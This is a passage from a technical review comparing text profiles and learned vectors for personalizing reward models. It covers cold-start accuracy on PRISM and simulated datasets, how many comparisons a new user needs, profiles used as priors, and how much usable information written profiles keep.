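On Pets, the methods that use text profiles are much more accurate than the others. Three choices in favour of birds can become the profile "prefers birds", and the reward model has learned from cats and dogs to favour the response about the animal named in the profile. That rule works for any animal the language model knows. VPL's encoder only had to learn to tell cat lovers from dog lovers, so there was no reason for a bird lover's choices to produce a useful vector. VPL's accuracy on Pets is indistinguishable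 from guessing.

Most of this advantage comes from describing users in text rather than from PLUS's training. The untrained summarizer reached 85.8%, and its margin of error overlaps with the trained summarizer's. The task also suits text unusually well, because a single word expresses everything that distinguishes the users.

On PRISM, both models that ignore the user beat every model that receives information about the user. The differences may be due to chance. If each of the 308 people contributed one comparison, as in the team's test of GPT-4o, each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, and PLUS is only 3.2 points behind the shared model. But PLUS was about three points ahead of the shared model on known users, and all the other methods that use personal information also did worse relative to the shared model on new users than on known ones. Still, these comparisons all use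 the same baseline and test set, so a lucky score for the shared model could have produced the whole pattern.

A second team, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), found the same problem with VPL in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. On new PRISM users, the shared model scored 60.2%, VPL 58.8%, LoRe 59.7% and PAL 60.8%. These are averages over five runs with different data splits, with margins of about one point.

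The team's own method, VRF, did slightly better at 61.6%, only half a point below its score for known users. VRF combines an encoder with a reward basis. The encoder turns each past comparison into an estimate of the user's tastes, with an uncertainty, then averages the estimates, giving more weight to the more certain ones. The user's weights on the scoring functions depend on how close this average lies to several reference points that all users share. During training, VRF also lowers its confidence in a prediction when the scoring functions that matter to the user give conflicting scores. On PRISM, this made the predicted probabilities considerably more reliable than the shared model's. A learned vector can therefore improve on the shared model for new users, at least in tests by the team that designed it, but the gain of 1.4 points is small.

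Vector methods differ in how well they handle new users. Lee and colleagues found that, on simulated users with very diverse tastes, PReF's accuracy dropped from 94.4% for known users to 81.1% for new ones, well below the shared model's 90.5%. VRF scored over 95% for both groups.

### Why profiles did not help new PRISM users

Nam and colleagues blame the small dataset, which gave them about 20,000 training comparisons. This is plausible, but a model can sometimes generalize from few people. The reward features of Barreto and colleagues generalized from 60 synthetic users to 500 others with different combinations of tastes. Those users applied fixed rules without error, whereas a real person may choose differently depending on the topic or their mood. The amount and consistency of evidence from each person may therefore matter as much as the number of people.

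The models may also have used the personal information to recognize individuals. One PRISM participant rated the importance of eight qualities as 84, 100, 100, 100, 71, 94, 100 and 100. Probably nobody else gave the same answers, so a reward model could associate the sequence with this person's choices without learning what a 71 for diversity means. That would help it predict the person's choices in their next conversation but not a stranger's choices, much as *Beyond Demographics* found for unusual combinations of demographic attributes. Developers could test this by rounding the ratings to "low", "medium" and "high", so that many people share each description. If accuracy for new users then rises, memorization was probably part of the problem.

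The survey ratings are also a poor version of a stated profile. They record how much someone cares about factuality or safety, but not whether the person wants long answers or would like the model to take sides on abortion. The model that scored 62.3% did not receive the participants' written descriptions of how they wanted an AI system to behave, so its result shows that the eight ratings add little, but not what a written description could add. Even a good description might not match behaviour. *Drift* (2025), which presents another personalization method, notes that PRISM's participants did not necessarily choose responses that matched their profiles.

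Finally, a profile may be irrelevant to the question. If someone asks whether Jesus was the son of God, it doesn't help to know that they like bullet points, and a model trained to use the profile in every prediction may give it too much weight. Ma and colleagues found that general-purpose reward models became less accurate when the team simply added a user's past interactions to the input. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) has an LLM judge give a certainty score from 1 to 100, with the lowest scores reserved for profiles that offer little evidence about the choice. A system could fall back on the shared score whenever certainty is low.

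### Conversations and hints that come before comparisons

A user new to the reward model may already have a year of conversations with the chatbot, and PLUS can write a profile from them. Its accuracy on the UltraFeedback sets barely changed when it was given only the responses users had chosen. A reward model given the same conversations as raw examples scored 58.6% on P-2, about ten points below PLUS, and 57.0% on P-4, about five points below. But the simulated test users belong to types seen in training, so this result doesn't show that PLUS can predict the preferences of an unfamiliar type of user.

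Nam and colleagues also tested a hint from the system's designer, who may know which qualities usually matter but not what a particular user wants. They added a sentence saying that users typically care about helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. With the hint, PLUS's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 70.3% on P-2 and from 61.8% to 62.7% on P-4. These gains are smaller than the variation between training runs on P-2. With raw examples, the hint made no difference on P-2 and lowered accuracy slightly on P-4.

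The hint may have added little because training had already taught PLUS which qualities to look for. It could be more useful to a writer without that training, such as GPT-4o. The hint can help a model interpret a person's choices, but because it is the same for every user, a model can't use it to tell Ana from Ben when it has no choices from either of them.

### A minute of writing or five favourite films

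Recommender systems, which suggest films or products, faced the cold-start problem before chatbots did. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) compared written descriptions with chosen items from the same 153 people. Each person wrote a short paragraph about the films they liked, then named five favourites. They did the same for films they disliked. Later, they rated 40 films, including 20 picked at random from popular and less popular titles.

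The team gave either the description or the five favourites to PaLM, a Google language model with 62 billion parameters. PaLM also received the same kind of information about three other people as examples, then ranked the films by the probability it assigned to each title as a continuation of the text. Conventional recommenders, which learn from many other people's ratings, ranked the same films from the five favourites alone. The scores below measure the quality of the top ten, where 1 is the best possible ranking. The margins of error are about 0.03 for the random films and 0.04 for the unseen films.

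| Ranking method | 20 random films | Films the person had not seen |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.532 | 0.511 |
| Most popular first | 0.624 | 0.534 |
| Conventional recommenders, five favourites | 0.592 to 0.644 | 0.559 to 0.577 |
| PaLM, five favourites | 0.636 | 0.572 |
| PaLM, description | 0.650 | 0.571 |
| PaLM, description and favourites | 0.640 | 0.570 |

The description was as useful as the favourites, and people typically took 67 seconds to write it, compared with 174 seconds to choose five films. Descriptions written after people had listed their favourites worked no better, so people didn't need the list to remind them of their tastes. Combining the description with the favourites didn't clearly help, which suggests that both mostly conveyed the same information.

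This is good evidence that a new user's own words can replace a handful of choices. It is weaker evidence that they beat a generic default, because on the random films the description scored only 0.026 higher than ranking by popularity. On PRISM, the equivalent default is a shared reward model. Films are also easier to describe than chatbot responses. Many people in the study wrote that they liked comedies or disliked horror, and PaLM had already learned which films those words covered. Few people have such familiar words for how much an AI system should hedge.

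### Asking new users instead of waiting

Later work has tried to fill in the profile through conversation. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users*, trained a three-billion-parameter chatbot on dialogues with simulated users. An LLM played each user from a hidden profile and revealed details gradually. After every turn, the chatbot wrote down its current guess at the profile and earned a reward of

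2 × correct entries / (entries guessed + entries in the true profile).

If the true profile has six entries and the chatbot lists four, of which three are correct, the reward is 2 × 3 / (4 + 6) = 0.6. Guessing more entries raises the reward only if enough of them are right. The chatbot received a second reward when its response suited the profile it had inferred.

In dialogues with users who were not in the training data, the chatbot's responses scored 73.4 out of 100 for how well they matched the user's preferences. The best result from prompting the same model without this training was 52.4. But these users were simulated, and real ones may reveal less about themselves. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play their participants, it volunteered more personal information than the real people did and repeated details from its assigned profile far more often. A chatbot trained on such users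 may rely on clues that real new users don't give.

The chatbot could also ask new users about their preferences directly. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes CAPE, which first uses other people's complete profiles to learn which preferences tend to occur together. For instance, people who want detailed explanations often also value worked examples. CAPE then chooses informative questions and uses each answer to update its estimates of preferences it hasn't asked about. Its estimates matched users' true preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a system trained by reinforcement learning to ask questions. That system also needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions.

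CAPE's success complicates the argument for text because the new user supplies only a few answers, and much of the profile comes from patterns among other people. PAL's prototypes and other shared features make up for missing data in the same way. If a stated profile is interpreted literally, nothing fills in what the person didn't think to mention.

There is little direct evidence on how text-based reward models perform for new users. *P-GenRM* (2026) introduces a model that turns information about a user into a written persona and a list of criteria for judging responses. In a cold-start test on questions from three domains, its average rank correlation was 0.638, compared with 0.581 for SynthesizeMe and 0.619 for a much larger general-purpose model. Each domain's score is consistent with a ranking of only six items, in which the smallest possible change moves the score by 0.057. P-GenRM's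 lead of 0.019 over the larger model is equivalent to one such change in one of the three domains.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would ask many real people to describe their preferences in their own words before they see any responses. Developers would then train two reward models from the same language model and the same comparisons, giving only one of them the descriptions and the other no user information. The test set would include only people who contributed nothing to the training data. The first measurement would come before the models receive any comparisons from these people, because that is when a stated profile should help most.

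The test would need to be much larger than those run so far. Suppose that exactly one of the two models is right in 20% of comparisons. The standard error of the difference in accuracy is then about √(0.2/n), where n is the number of comparisons. With 308 comparisons this is 2.5 points, so the test would reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more. Detecting a two-point difference would take about 4,000 comparisons, and more if each person contributed several, since one person's choices tend to resemble each other.

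PRISM is large enough for a first test on new users. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset that combines a preference survey with the same person's ratings of several responses to one prompt. After removing unusable responses, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) retained 7,978 conversations from 1,396 people. Researchers could divide these people into five groups, train on four and test on the fifth, then repeat until each group has been tested once. The descriptions participants wrote should also stay valid for some time, since 92% of those who returned for PRISM-X agreed that theirs still reflected their preferences two years later.

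The experiment should include a swap test, in which each person's description is replaced with someone else's. If people's own descriptions beat both the swapped ones and the shared model, text has an advantage at cold start. If they beat the swapped descriptions but not the shared model, they contain useful information that the reward model hasn't learned to use well. Researchers should also report accuracy separately for comparisons in which the shared model gives the two responses similar scores, because a description can most easily change the prediction there.

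## How many comparisons each method needs

How fast a system learns from a new user's choices between responses depends on how many comparisons that user makes and how many people's comparisons trained the shared parts, such as an encoder, a reward basis or a reward model that reads profiles. Developers can recruit more people for training, but a new user may only ever make a handful of comparisons.

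### What a few choices can reveal

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and usually less because choices are noisy. If half of all users prefer detailed responses by one point and the other half prefer concise ones by one point, each person picks the kind they prefer 73% of the time. One choice then provides only 0.16 bits about which group the person belongs to.

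The same limit appears when a system estimates a user's weight on a single feature, such as detail. If two responses differ by one unit on that feature and the user picks the more detailed one with probability p, the comparison adds p(1 − p) to the statistical information about the weight. This is at most 0.25, when the choice is even. After n such comparisons the standard error of the weight is 1/√(n/4), or

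2/√n,

which is 0.63 after 10 comparisons and 0.20 after 100. Halving the error takes four times as many choices.

An error of 0.63 is large. Someone with a true weight of 0.5 picks the more detailed response 62% of the time. In ten choices, this person has a 13% chance of picking the concise response at least six times and an 18% chance of splitting evenly. So in almost a third of cases, ten choices would not show which kind of response the person prefers. In practice, learning the weights is often harder. If the responses differ by only half a unit, the error doubles. If there are six features and each comparison varies only one, it takes 60 comparisons to learn all six weights as precisely as one can be learned from ten.

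A weight fitted to so few choices can predict worse than the population average. If people's weights typically lie a distance s from the average, using the average for everyone gives an error of about s. The fitted weight's error is about 2/√n after n comparisons, so it is smaller only when n is more than 4/s². This takes more than 16 comparisons if s is 0.5 and more than 100 if s is 0.2. This may be why the reward features of Barreto and colleagues did worse than a shared model until users had made more than five choices.

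### A profile as a prior

The usual remedy is a prior, a guess about the weight with a stated uncertainty, which the system combines with the choices. A prior with standard deviation s adds 1/s² to the information. If s is 0.5, the total after ten comparisons is 4 + 2.5 = 6.5, and the error falls from 0.63 to 1/√6.5, or 0.39. The prior counts for as much as 16 comparisons, so the combined estimate after n choices is

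(16 × prior guess + n × estimate from choices) / (16 + n).

Without any information about a user, the best guess for their weights is the population average. A text profile can improve on that guess. If weights have a standard deviation of 0.5 across people and a profile explains half of the variance, the remaining standard deviation is 0.35. The prior is then worth 32 comparisons, 16 more than without the profile. The benefit shrinks as the user makes more comparisons. After 100, the error is 0.17 with the profile and 0.19 without it.

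A wrong profile distorts the estimate most when the user has made few choices. In the earlier example, Ben's weight on detail is −0.4 and Ana's is 0.8. If a system starts Ben with Ana's weight and a standard deviation of 0.5, its estimate after ten of his choices is on average (16 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.4) / 26 = 0.34, so it still predicts that he likes detail. The average estimate reaches zero after 32 choices and −0.23 after 100. With a standard deviation of 1, the profile would count as four comparisons instead of 16, and the average estimate would reach zero after eight choices.

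A reward model that reads profiles does not carry out this calculation. Its training determines how much it relies on the text. If the profile is its only information about the user, the user's further choices have no effect on its scores until someone rewrites the profile.

### How many people the shared parts need

Pooling data across users saves each of them a great deal of effort. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a reward model trained separately for each person needed about 25 times as many comparisons to match PReF, their reward-basis method. But the shared parts need enough data of their own, and Chen and colleagues separate the two requirements in their theory of PAL. They analyse the linear version of PAL-A, in which D is the length of the embedding that represents a response, K is the number of prototypes, N is the number of training users, and m is the number of comparisons from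 each user. For known users, PAL's expected loss exceeds the best achievable loss by at most about

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm)),

leaving out constants and logarithms. Once N reaches about D², this simplifies to √(K/m), so the comparisons needed from each person grow in proportion to K. For new users the limit is about

√((D² + DK²) / N) + √(K/m).

The first term depends only on the training population, so more choices by the new user don't reduce it. The second term shrinks with the square root of the number of those choices, as does the error in estimating a single weight.

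The theorem offers little practical guidance on how many people to recruit. Reward models with eight billion parameters often use embeddings of 4,096 numbers, for which D² is almost 17 million people. With 1,000 training users, the first term is about 130, even though the loss in the theorem cannot exceed 1. The formula gives only an upper limit, and PAL can do much better when the embedding already captures what people care about. With simulated users, Chen and colleagues found that 40 comparisons brought accuracy for new users close to that for known ones. On the Reddit summaries, 20 were enough, and PAL outperformed the rival methods with as few as two.

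LoRe's experiments show how differently researchers divide the data between the two supplies. The accuracies below are the published ones for new users, with the most diverse simulated population in PersonalLLM, a dataset whose users are mixtures of ten existing reward models:

| Dataset | Training users | Comparisons per training user | Comparisons per new user | Shared model | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
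| PersonalLLM | 1,000 (simulated) | 45 | 9 | 86.4% | 93.3% |
| Reddit TL;DR | 20 | 100 | 50 | 60.0% | 66.2% |
| PRISM | 643 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 61.0% | 71.0% |

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, which would be remarkable with only about four choices per person, does not seem to be real. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) obtained lower accuracies for LoRe in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, and LoRe's developers told them that a preprocessing bug had affected the published figures. The bug may also explain why Rezk and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's gains.

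The PRISM experiment also had very little data for learning the shared parts. The smallest basis that Bose and colleagues considered has two scoring functions with 4,096 parameters each, but the training users supplied only about 2,500 comparisons in total. A model with more parameters than comparisons can easily memorize its training data. Eldagla and colleagues observed memorization on Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries, even though their 200 users had a median of 225 comparisons each. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of the held-out ones, below the 64% achieved by the general reward model that supplied its embeddings.

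### Learning curves that disagree

Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe's accuracy rose steadily as new users supplied more comparisons, while VPL and PAL hardly improved. Eldagla and colleagues also tested the effect of adding comparisons, using their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD). RBD splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation. It penalizes large deviations, which acts like a prior centred on the average user. The researchers trained RBD on 140 Community Alignment users, then froze the shared parts and fitted deviations for 60 others.

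The personal deviations never improved on the shared weights. With five comparisons, they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and the difference disappeared as the number rose to 50. They also showed no benefit for known users with at least 200 comparisons each. In a swap test on PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own fitted direction predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen person's.

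To check whether the method could have detected personal tastes, the team added an artificial preference signal to PRISM's embeddings. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of comparisons per user, so the data were enough to detect a strong taste of the kind RBD is built to find. The team acknowledges that real tastes may be weaker, or may not correspond to a fixed direction in the embedding. Weak tastes would fit the arithmetic above. If people's weights differ from the average by only 0.1, a fitted weight needs about 400 comparisons to improve on the average weight.

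### Choosing informative questions

A system can learn more from the same number of choices if it selects what to ask. After each answer, PReF refits the user's weights and computes a matrix that records how much it knows about them:

H = Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ + βI.

Here d is the difference between the two responses' features in a past comparison, p is the predicted probability of the choice, and I is the identity matrix. β is the strength of a penalty on large weights, which acts as a prior centred on zero. With one feature and both responses equally likely to be chosen, H is n/4 + β, the same sum of information as before. PReF finds the direction in which H is smallest, where the weights are most uncertain, and guides an LLM to write two responses that differ in that direction.

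For example, Carla may have answered ten questions in which the responses differed by one unit in detail and not at all in directness. If β is 1 and she was equally likely to choose either response each time, H is 3.5 for detail and 1 for directness, so the errors of the two weights are 0.53 and 1. Ten more questions about detail would reduce the first error to 0.41 and leave the second at 1. Ten questions about directness would instead reduce the second error to 0.53 and leave the first unchanged.

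Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones, and they say PReF can determine a user's weights with 10 to 20. Their comparison with other methods on Attributes, a dataset of simulated users, supports this range:

| Method | 5 comparisons | 10 comparisons | 20 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
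| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

The margins of error are about two points. The paper's text says the scores measure how well each method predicts choices, but the caption calls them win rates for the resulting responses. In either case, PReF gains little after ten comparisons, and VPL gains nothing.

These users are unusually easy to identify, though. Each has two traits drawn from seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short responses, which makes 84 possible types. Identifying one type takes log₂ 84 = 6.4 bits, so seven well-chosen questions could be enough if the answers contained no errors. Needing 10 to 20 is about what one would expect for such simple users, and real people may need more. The study with 28 volunteers used 15 choices from each person and tested no other number, so it does not show where the benefit levels off. Selecting questions also requires the user's cooperation,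 because a system that learns from existing choices cannot control what the user was choosing between.

### Learning where to start

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, try to learn more from a few comparisons by training the weights that every user starts from. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses a reward basis with two scoring functions. For each training user, MRM adjusts the shared starting weights with one gradient step on 10% of that person's comparisons. It then tests the adjusted weights on the other 90% and updates both the starting weights and the scoring functions to improve the result. The starting weights are therefore trained to work best after a small adjustment, and may differ from the average of the users' final weights. MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it still predicts badly, so that the majority's tastes do not dominate.

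The team compared MRM with vector methods and with SynthesizeMe on the same new users. On PRISM, each method could learn from half of a person's roughly six conversations, and on Reddit TL;DR from 50 comparisons. The margins are standard deviations over 20 random splits of the users:

| Method | PRISM, new users | Reddit TL;DR, new users |
|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 64.2 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 0.8% |
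| VPL | 64.0 ± 1.2% | 67.7 ± 1.0% |
| LoRe | 63.1 ± 0.8% | 68.6 ± 1.2% |
| SynthesizeMe, prompted judge | 63.4 ± 1.2% | 66.3 ± 2.2% |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.5 ± 1.1% | 68.0 ± 1.3% |
| MRM | 64.9 ± 0.4% | 69.0 ± 0.8% |

Without the learned starting point, MRM's accuracy on new PRISM users fell to 63.1%, the same as LoRe's, so the starting point evidently adds more than a percentage point when data are scarce. But MRM leads the shared model by only 0.7 points on PRISM and 1.2 on Reddit TL;DR. A version with newer embeddings reached 65.2% and 69.6%, respectively, though part of that increase presumably comes from the embeddings.

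Some of MRM's gain may also come from better shared scoring. MRM adjusts each user's weights with one step of the Adam optimizer. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate, which is 0.001 on PRISM. A step that small would leave each person's scores close to everyone else's unless the weights are tiny or the scoring functions produce very large values. Testing the unadjusted starting weights would show how much the personal step contributes.

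### Whether the curves cross

A fixed text profile, such as a paragraph written when the user signed up, will probably be more accurate than a learned vector at first and less accurate later. Under the assumptions used above, a fixed profile that explains half of the variation in a weight leaves an error of 0.35 however many choices the user makes. A vector that starts from the population average has an error of 2/√(16 + n) after n comparisons, which falls to 0.35 after 16. If the profile explained only a quarter of the variation, the vector would match it after about five comparisons, and if it explained three quarters, after 48. With six weights and comparisons that each vary one feature, the vector would need six times as many comparisons in each case. This argument doesn't cover inferred profiles, which can improve as the LLM sees more choices.

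Ryan and colleagues tested SynthesizeMe on Chatbot Arena with 2 to 15 past comparisons per user, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama as the judge. Accuracy rose by almost 0.8 points for each additional comparison, and five comparisons were enough to make the judge more accurate than it was without information about the user. Accuracy cannot keep rising at that rate for long, since another 50 comparisons would add almost 40 points.

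The curve may also overstate how much a longer history helps a given person. Each point includes only users with at least that many past comparisons, so the group changes as the number rises, and few people remain at the highest counts. Since this judge's gain in the earlier ablation came from the examples of past choices, more history may also have provided better examples without improving the written persona.

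The team preferred Chatbot Arena for this test because a PRISM user's comparisons often concern the same few topics. Counting pairs can also overstate the evidence about a user. Four rated responses to one prompt yield six pairs, but there are only 24 ways to rank four responses, so the six pairs together contain at most 4.6 bits. Two studies that both report 20 comparisons per user may therefore have very different amounts of evidence about each person.

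No published study appears to have tested text profiles and learned vectors on the same users, from a few comparisons to hundreds. Cai and colleagues came close. They plotted learning curves for new users with methods including VPL, LoRe and MRM, but left out SynthesizeMe because all the examples together exceeded the model's input limit. In their curves, VPL did well with few comparisons, while LoRe improved noticeably only with more. Bose and colleagues reported the reverse pattern.

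The main results weakly suggest that fine-tuned SynthesizeMe does better with few comparisons per user and LoRe does better with many. Fine-tuned SynthesizeMe is 1.4 points ahead of LoRe on PRISM, where people made few choices, and 0.6 points behind on Reddit TL;DR, where they made 50. But these differences are about the size of the variation between splits, and the two datasets also differ in subject matter and number of training users. VPL trails fine-tuned SynthesizeMe slightly on both datasets.

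A proper test would need people who have each made many comparisons. Ryan and colleagues typically had fewer than 25 comparisons per user, and note that academic researchers have no large dataset of real preferences collected over hundreds of conversations. Two existing datasets would allow a first attempt. Reddit TL;DR has 40 annotators with nearly 4,000 comparisons each, although all concern summaries. In the Community Alignment sample that Eldagla and colleagues used, 141 people had at least 200 comparisons each.

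Researchers could set aside each person's last 30 comparisons for testing and give every method the same first 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 170. With 141 people, that would provide about 4,200 test comparisons, enough to detect differences of roughly two points if each person's choices were independent of each other. Each history length should be tested on the same people, with a shared model as a baseline and a swap test, and the LLM should rewrite each profile whenever the history grows. Researchers should also repeat the experiment with different numbers of training users, since a vector that outperforms a text profile after 50 comparisons with 1,000 training users might need far more comparisons with 100.

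## Whether words or vectors capture subtle tastes

A longer user history helps only if the user representation can capture the preferences that the history reveals. Supporters of vectors say that some tastes are hard to put into words, while supporters of text reply that a short vector or a small reward basis restricts what can be represented more than text does.

Suppose Dana prefers a dry tone to a cheerful one. A system that uses text profiles can lose this taste at three points. Dana may be unable to say what she likes, so a stated profile will omit it. An LLM that infers her profile from her choices may mistake her taste for a preference for brevity, because dry responses tend to be short. Or the profile may correctly mention a dry tone, but the reward model may be unable to distinguish a dry response from a dull one.

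Neither an inferred profile nor a learned vector requires Dana to describe herself, but a vector can also fail to capture her taste. The encoder may not extract it from her choices, or the reward basis may contain no feature for tone. So when a text profile predicts badly, the limits of language may not be the cause. The user may have been unable to describe the taste, the summarizer may have left it out, or the reward model may have been unable to use it.

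### Measuring usable information

Sorensen and colleagues measure how much a representation helps their decoder, the model that predicts a person's ratings. They fine-tune the decoder once with the representation in its input and once without any information about the person, then test both versions on people who contributed nothing to the training. If x is the item, y is the person's rating and g is the representation, the usable information is

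I = H(y | x) − H(y | x, g).

H is the average of −ln p(y) over the test ratings, where p(y) is the probability the decoder gave to the actual rating. The usable information is therefore how much the held-out loss falls when the decoder receives the representation. It is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose people pick each of two responses equally often. Without information about the person, the decoder gives both a probability of 50%, and the loss is 0.693 nats. With raw examples, it is 80% sure and right 80% of the time, which lowers the loss to 0.500. With a written profile, it is 75% sure and right 75% of the time, for a loss of 0.562. The examples therefore lower the loss by 0.193 nats and the profile by 0.131, or 68% as much. The profile keeps a larger share of the gain in accuracy, 25 of 30 percentage points, because the loss also depends on the decoder's confidence.

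The result depends on both the representation and the decoder. A low value can mean that the summary left something out or that the decoder could not use what was in it.

### What written profiles keep

The table shows the usable information, in nats, for the four large datasets. OpinionQA contains answers to US opinion surveys, DICES contains judgements of whether chatbot conversations are toxic, and ValuePrism contains moral judgements.

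| Information about the person | OpinionQA | Hate speech | DICES | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All demographics | 0.128 | 0.003 | 0.002 | – |
| Profile by Gemma 2, 9B | 0.069 | 0.014 | −0.015 | 0.220 |
| Profile by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.117 | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.286 |
| Raw examples | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.105 | 0.305 |
| Share kept by Gemini's profile | 74% | 76% | 71% | 94% |

Raw examples provide the most information in every case, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's profiles keep over 70% of it. How much a profile keeps depends heavily on the model that writes it. On hate speech, the small Gemma model's profiles kept only 18%, although both models read the same ratings and the same type of model decoded the profiles. Much of the loss therefore came from the summarizer rather than from the limits of language, and newer LLMs may lose less than Gemini did.

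Demographics add almost no information on hate speech and DICES. OpinionQA is the exception, because political ideology predicts political opinions well. On that dataset, demographics provide slightly more information than Gemini's profiles. Giving the decoder both raised the total to 0.158 nats, the same as the raw examples. The profiles had therefore left out 0.041 nats of information that could easily be put into words as a few plain facts.

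Two of the percentages are probably too favourable to profiles. In ValuePrism, each "person" is a named value, right or duty, so a short phrase can describe it completely. On DICES, the decoder was given at most 16 raw examples, while Gemini could use every rating set aside for building the profile, about 200 on average. Accuracy was still rising between 8 and 16 examples, so the profile must capture less than 71% of the information in the full set of ratings.

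A smaller experiment shows what this sort of profile omits. The team trained a decoder to predict the written reasons people in a British opinion study gave for their answers. Raw examples helped, but profiles did not help significantly. Some participants opened every justification with the same phrase, and some always wrote briefly. The profile writer was instructed to describe general values and beliefs, which don't include such habits. The dataset was the smallest of the six, which makes the negative result less certain.

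Sorensen and colleagues' main comparisons include no learned vectors. To add them, researchers could fit a vector to the same ratings that the profile writer reads and connect it to the same decoder. They could then measure what the vector adds when the decoder already has the profile:

H(y | x, profile) − H(y | x, profile, vector).

A clearly positive result would mean that the vector had kept information the profile lacked. If the difference disappeared when a better LLM rewrote the profiles, the original summarizer had left that information out. If it persisted with the best available writers and decoders, it would be evidence that some tastes are hard to put into words. Swapping the two terms would show what the profile adds to the vector, and repeating the test with vectors of different lengths would show how many numbers it takes to represent a person's taste.

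### How many tastes people differ on

The same study offers indirect evidence on the length question. The team took 100 of the written profiles at random and had the decoder predict every training rating under each one. An algorithm then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that gave the lowest total loss when each person received whichever one fitted them best. New people joined the cluster whose profile best predicted the ratings they had already given. The table shows how much of the raw examples' usable information this cluster profile kept:

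| Profiles available | OpinionQA | DICES | Hate speech | ValuePrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 60% | −5% | 0% |
| 4 | 69% | 88% | 37% | 20% |
| 8 | 77% | 93% | 46% | 23% |
| One written for each person | 74% | 71% | 76% | 94% |

The paper's text gives 51% for two clusters on OpinionQA, but its detailed results give 56%. With either figure, a single yes-or-no distinction captures most of the usable information on two of the datasets. On OpinionQA, the distinction is roughly between liberals and conservatives. On DICES, it is between people with high and low tolerance for offensive language, and these groups cut across all the demographic categories.

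A small number of clusters can reflect a small number of underlying tastes. If people differed on one taste that followed a bell curve, the best division into two, four or eight groups would capture 64%, 88% or 97% of its variance. With six independent and equally important tastes, the best two groups would capture only about 11%. The DICES figures are close to those for one taste. Because variance and usable information are different quantities, this only suggests that one broad sensitivity explains most of the disagreement on DICES. A short vector should be able to represent that sensitivity easily.

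On Hate speech and ValuePrism, by contrast, a handful of shared profiles captures less than half of the information, while profiles written for each person do much better. This supports the argument that a small shared set of types can be more limiting than describing people in words. However, the search considered only 100 candidate profiles, and ValuePrism covers more than 4,000 distinct values, so the algorithm may have missed good clusters, as Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge. Eight clusters are also much more restrictive than eight continuous weights, which can distinguish many more than eight kinds of people.

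On DICES, choosing each person's profile from eight ready-made ones scored 93%, compared with 71% when Gemini wrote a new profile for each person. The algorithm assigns a profile by testing how well it predicts the person's ratings, much as training fits a learned vector, whereas Gemini had to infer the reasons for the ratings. Words could therefore express what mattered on DICES, and the difficulty was finding the right ones for each person.

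None of these four datasets contains choices between chatbot responses. The study also includes PRISM, which does, but it has only about 8,000 choices, so the results are too noisy to settle much. The decoder's accuracy was 56.6% with no information, 58.0% with raw examples, 59.6% with the instructions participants had written for an AI system, and 60.4% with Gemini's profiles. It also scored 60.4% when given what was apparently just the order in which the survey had displayed its list of qualities, which should be irrelevant to anyone's taste.

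### Benchmarks that favour one side by construction

Simulated users avoid this noise, but their designers have to decide what counts as a taste. The simulated UltraFeedback users are defined by qualities already named and scored in the data, so a profile such as "values honesty" can describe a user completely. PLUS's lead over VPL on these users therefore can't show how well a summarizer would handle a taste that has no name.

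Simulated users help isolate the errors that remain when a profile is accurate. Nam and colleagues' reward model still made many errors when a sentence stated the user's true priorities. Those errors must come from the model's judgement of qualities such as honesty or from inconsistencies in the scores that determine the simulated choices.

There are similar benchmarks for images. *PreferThinker* (2025) trains a model to infer a written profile of someone's visual preferences from reference images, and rewards it for matching the correct profile supplied with the data. This reward only works if every user's taste can be correctly described in words.

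Other experiments give vectors a built-in advantage. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) simulates each user with a set of weights over several automatic image scores, and the user prefers whichever image has the higher weighted total. The method then fits weights over the same scores and predicts about 90% of held-out choices. As with the synthetic users of Barreto and colleagues, the learned vector has exactly the same form as the rule that produced the choices, while a written profile would have to describe that rule in words.

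### Tastes in images

Real image preferences should be a good test for vectors, since people often know which picture they like but can't explain why. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Premier* for a learned vector that steers an image generator. They trained the system on 1,000 users, each with 40 to 80 liked images. For a new user with eight images, the system keeps the original users' vectors fixed and learns only how to blend them.

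An automatic model of each user's taste scored Premier's images at 0.69 on average, compared with 0.52 for ViPer, which describes the user's preferences in words, and 0.40 for the generator without personalization. This is weaker evidence against words than the gap suggests, because Wang and colleagues gave ViPer machine-written captions. ViPer is designed to use people's comments on why they like or dislike an image, whereas a caption describes what is in the picture and may leave out what the user liked about it. Forty experts also preferred Premier's images, but they were not the users and judged each user's taste from six examples.

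In the experiments, blending the training users' vectors worked clearly better than fitting a new vector freely when a new user had fewer than eight images. With longer histories, the free vector scored higher. Blending seems to protect against overfitting when there is little data, but to become a constraint once there is enough to learn a more individual vector. In a test with 20 new users, training on 100 people instead of 1,000 lowered the score from 0.70 to 0.50.

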